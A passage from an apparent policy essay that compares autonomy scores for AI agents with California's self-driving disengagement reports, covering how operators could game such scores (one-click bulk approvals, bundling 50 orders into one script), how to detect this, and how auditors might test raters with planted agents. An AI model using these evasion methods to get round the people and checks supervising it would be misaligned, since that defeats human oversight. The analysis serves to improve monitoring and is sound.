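| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely |
| Hard braking (testing only) | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |

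The braking measure is the clearest improvement, because anyone with the car's data can apply the rule and get the same count. The system-failure measure still leaves companies room for judgment. If a car misjudges where a cyclist is heading and the driver takes over, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. Yet Khan and colleagues found that faulty predictions about other road users were the largest category of cause, accounting for about 24 per cent of disengagements with a known cause.

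The thresholds in the new rules are for driving experience. A company must test cars for 50,000 miles, or heavy trucks for 500,000, in each phase before moving to the next, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe.

Interruptions per turn in Claude Code closely resemble disengagements per mile for self-driving cars. A low rate can come from a good agent, an inattentive user or easy work, and the company chooses what to count. If a regulator rewarded low interruption rates, companies could lower them by steering customers towards simple tasks or by making the stop button harder to find.

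### Gaming and self-interest

Donald Campbell warned in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Firms could corrupt autonomy scores in several ways. For example, a firm whose trading agents score too high could have an employee approve 400 orders with one click at the end of each hour. The log would then contain human approval, and the score would probably fall, even though nobody had looked at the orders.

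The firm could also have the agent write one script that places 50 orders, instead of placing them in 50 tool calls. Under a limit on unapproved calls, the 50 orders would then count as one action. GitKraken's score creates the opposite incentive, since a developer can raise it by having the agent open files one at a time.

Operators with something to hide have the strongest reason to learn the rules, so gaming would weaken the score most in the cases that matter most. If the operators of half the 160 deployments that the cut-off correctly catches found a way under it, the score would flag 570 deployments, only 80 of them (14 per cent) correctly, and honest firms would make up a larger share of those under review.

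Some of this is detectable. If a reviewer approves every order, or takes only two seconds over each approval, the review is probably nominal, and a firm can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a bad order. Counting orders at the exchange would defeat bundling. Both remedies require records outside the log that the rater reads.

Providers have their own interests. Anthropic sells agents, computes the scores and advises governments on what follows from them. It told CAISI that requiring a person to approve every action would remove much of the efficiency benefit of agents. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and it published many of their limitations. It also asked NIST to encourage other companies to publish and to work towards shared definitions and metrics. But readers can't know whether Anthropic also calculated less reassuring measures and left them out. Announcing the measures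 before collecting the data would largely remove that doubt.

### The case for imperfect monitoring

Despite these criticisms, there is a good case that a flawed measure is better than none. In the example of 10,000 deployments, a score that is wrong three times out of four still finds problems 12 times as fast as random checks. Khan and colleagues drew a useful list of 38 kinds of fault from California's reports, even though the reports were poor. Anthropic also argues that without usage data, people would have wrongly expected experienced users to interrupt less, and would have designed oversight around that expectation.

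The reply is strongest when a flag leads only to a closer look. It is weaker when a score triggers a penalty or reassures people so much that they stop looking. California's measure may have shifted some testing to easier roads, a problem that would not have arisen without a measure. Regulators can limit such problems by using scores to choose what to inspect, keeping the exact cut-off private, and also collecting incident reports.

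### What auditors would need to see

Outside auditors would first need to repeat the scoring, which requires the exact prompts, the rater model's version, the rules for grouping and excluding calls, and a record of every change. They would also need to draw their own sample of logs, including logs from groups too small to publish, where the most unusual agents are likely to be. This is more access than Anthropic's own researchers have to API traffic, so it would require customers' consent and probably a secure system from which auditors could export only totals.

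To check whether the scores are right, auditors would need records from customers of who reviewed the agent's work, how long they took, what they changed and what later went wrong, because repeating the scoring would not show this. Examining a few dozen deployments this closely could tell auditors more about the scores' accuracy than scoring another million calls.

Missed cases are the hardest to check. Auditors could review all 650 flagged deployments and find that 25 per cent were flagged correctly. But the 40 missed cases are among the 9,350 unflagged deployments, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain only about four. Auditors could look first at deployments just below the cut-off and at those named in incident reports, though neither group is typical of the rest.

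An auditor could also open ordinary customer accounts and plant agents whose supervision is known exactly. Some would have careful human review, some would have none, and some would have a person who approves requests without reading them. The provider would score these agents without knowing they were planted. If it flagged 80 of 100 planted agents that ought to cause concern, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 71 to 87 per cent. Planted agents may differ from real ones, but this test exposes no customer's data, and an auditor could repeat it whenever the provider changed its rater.
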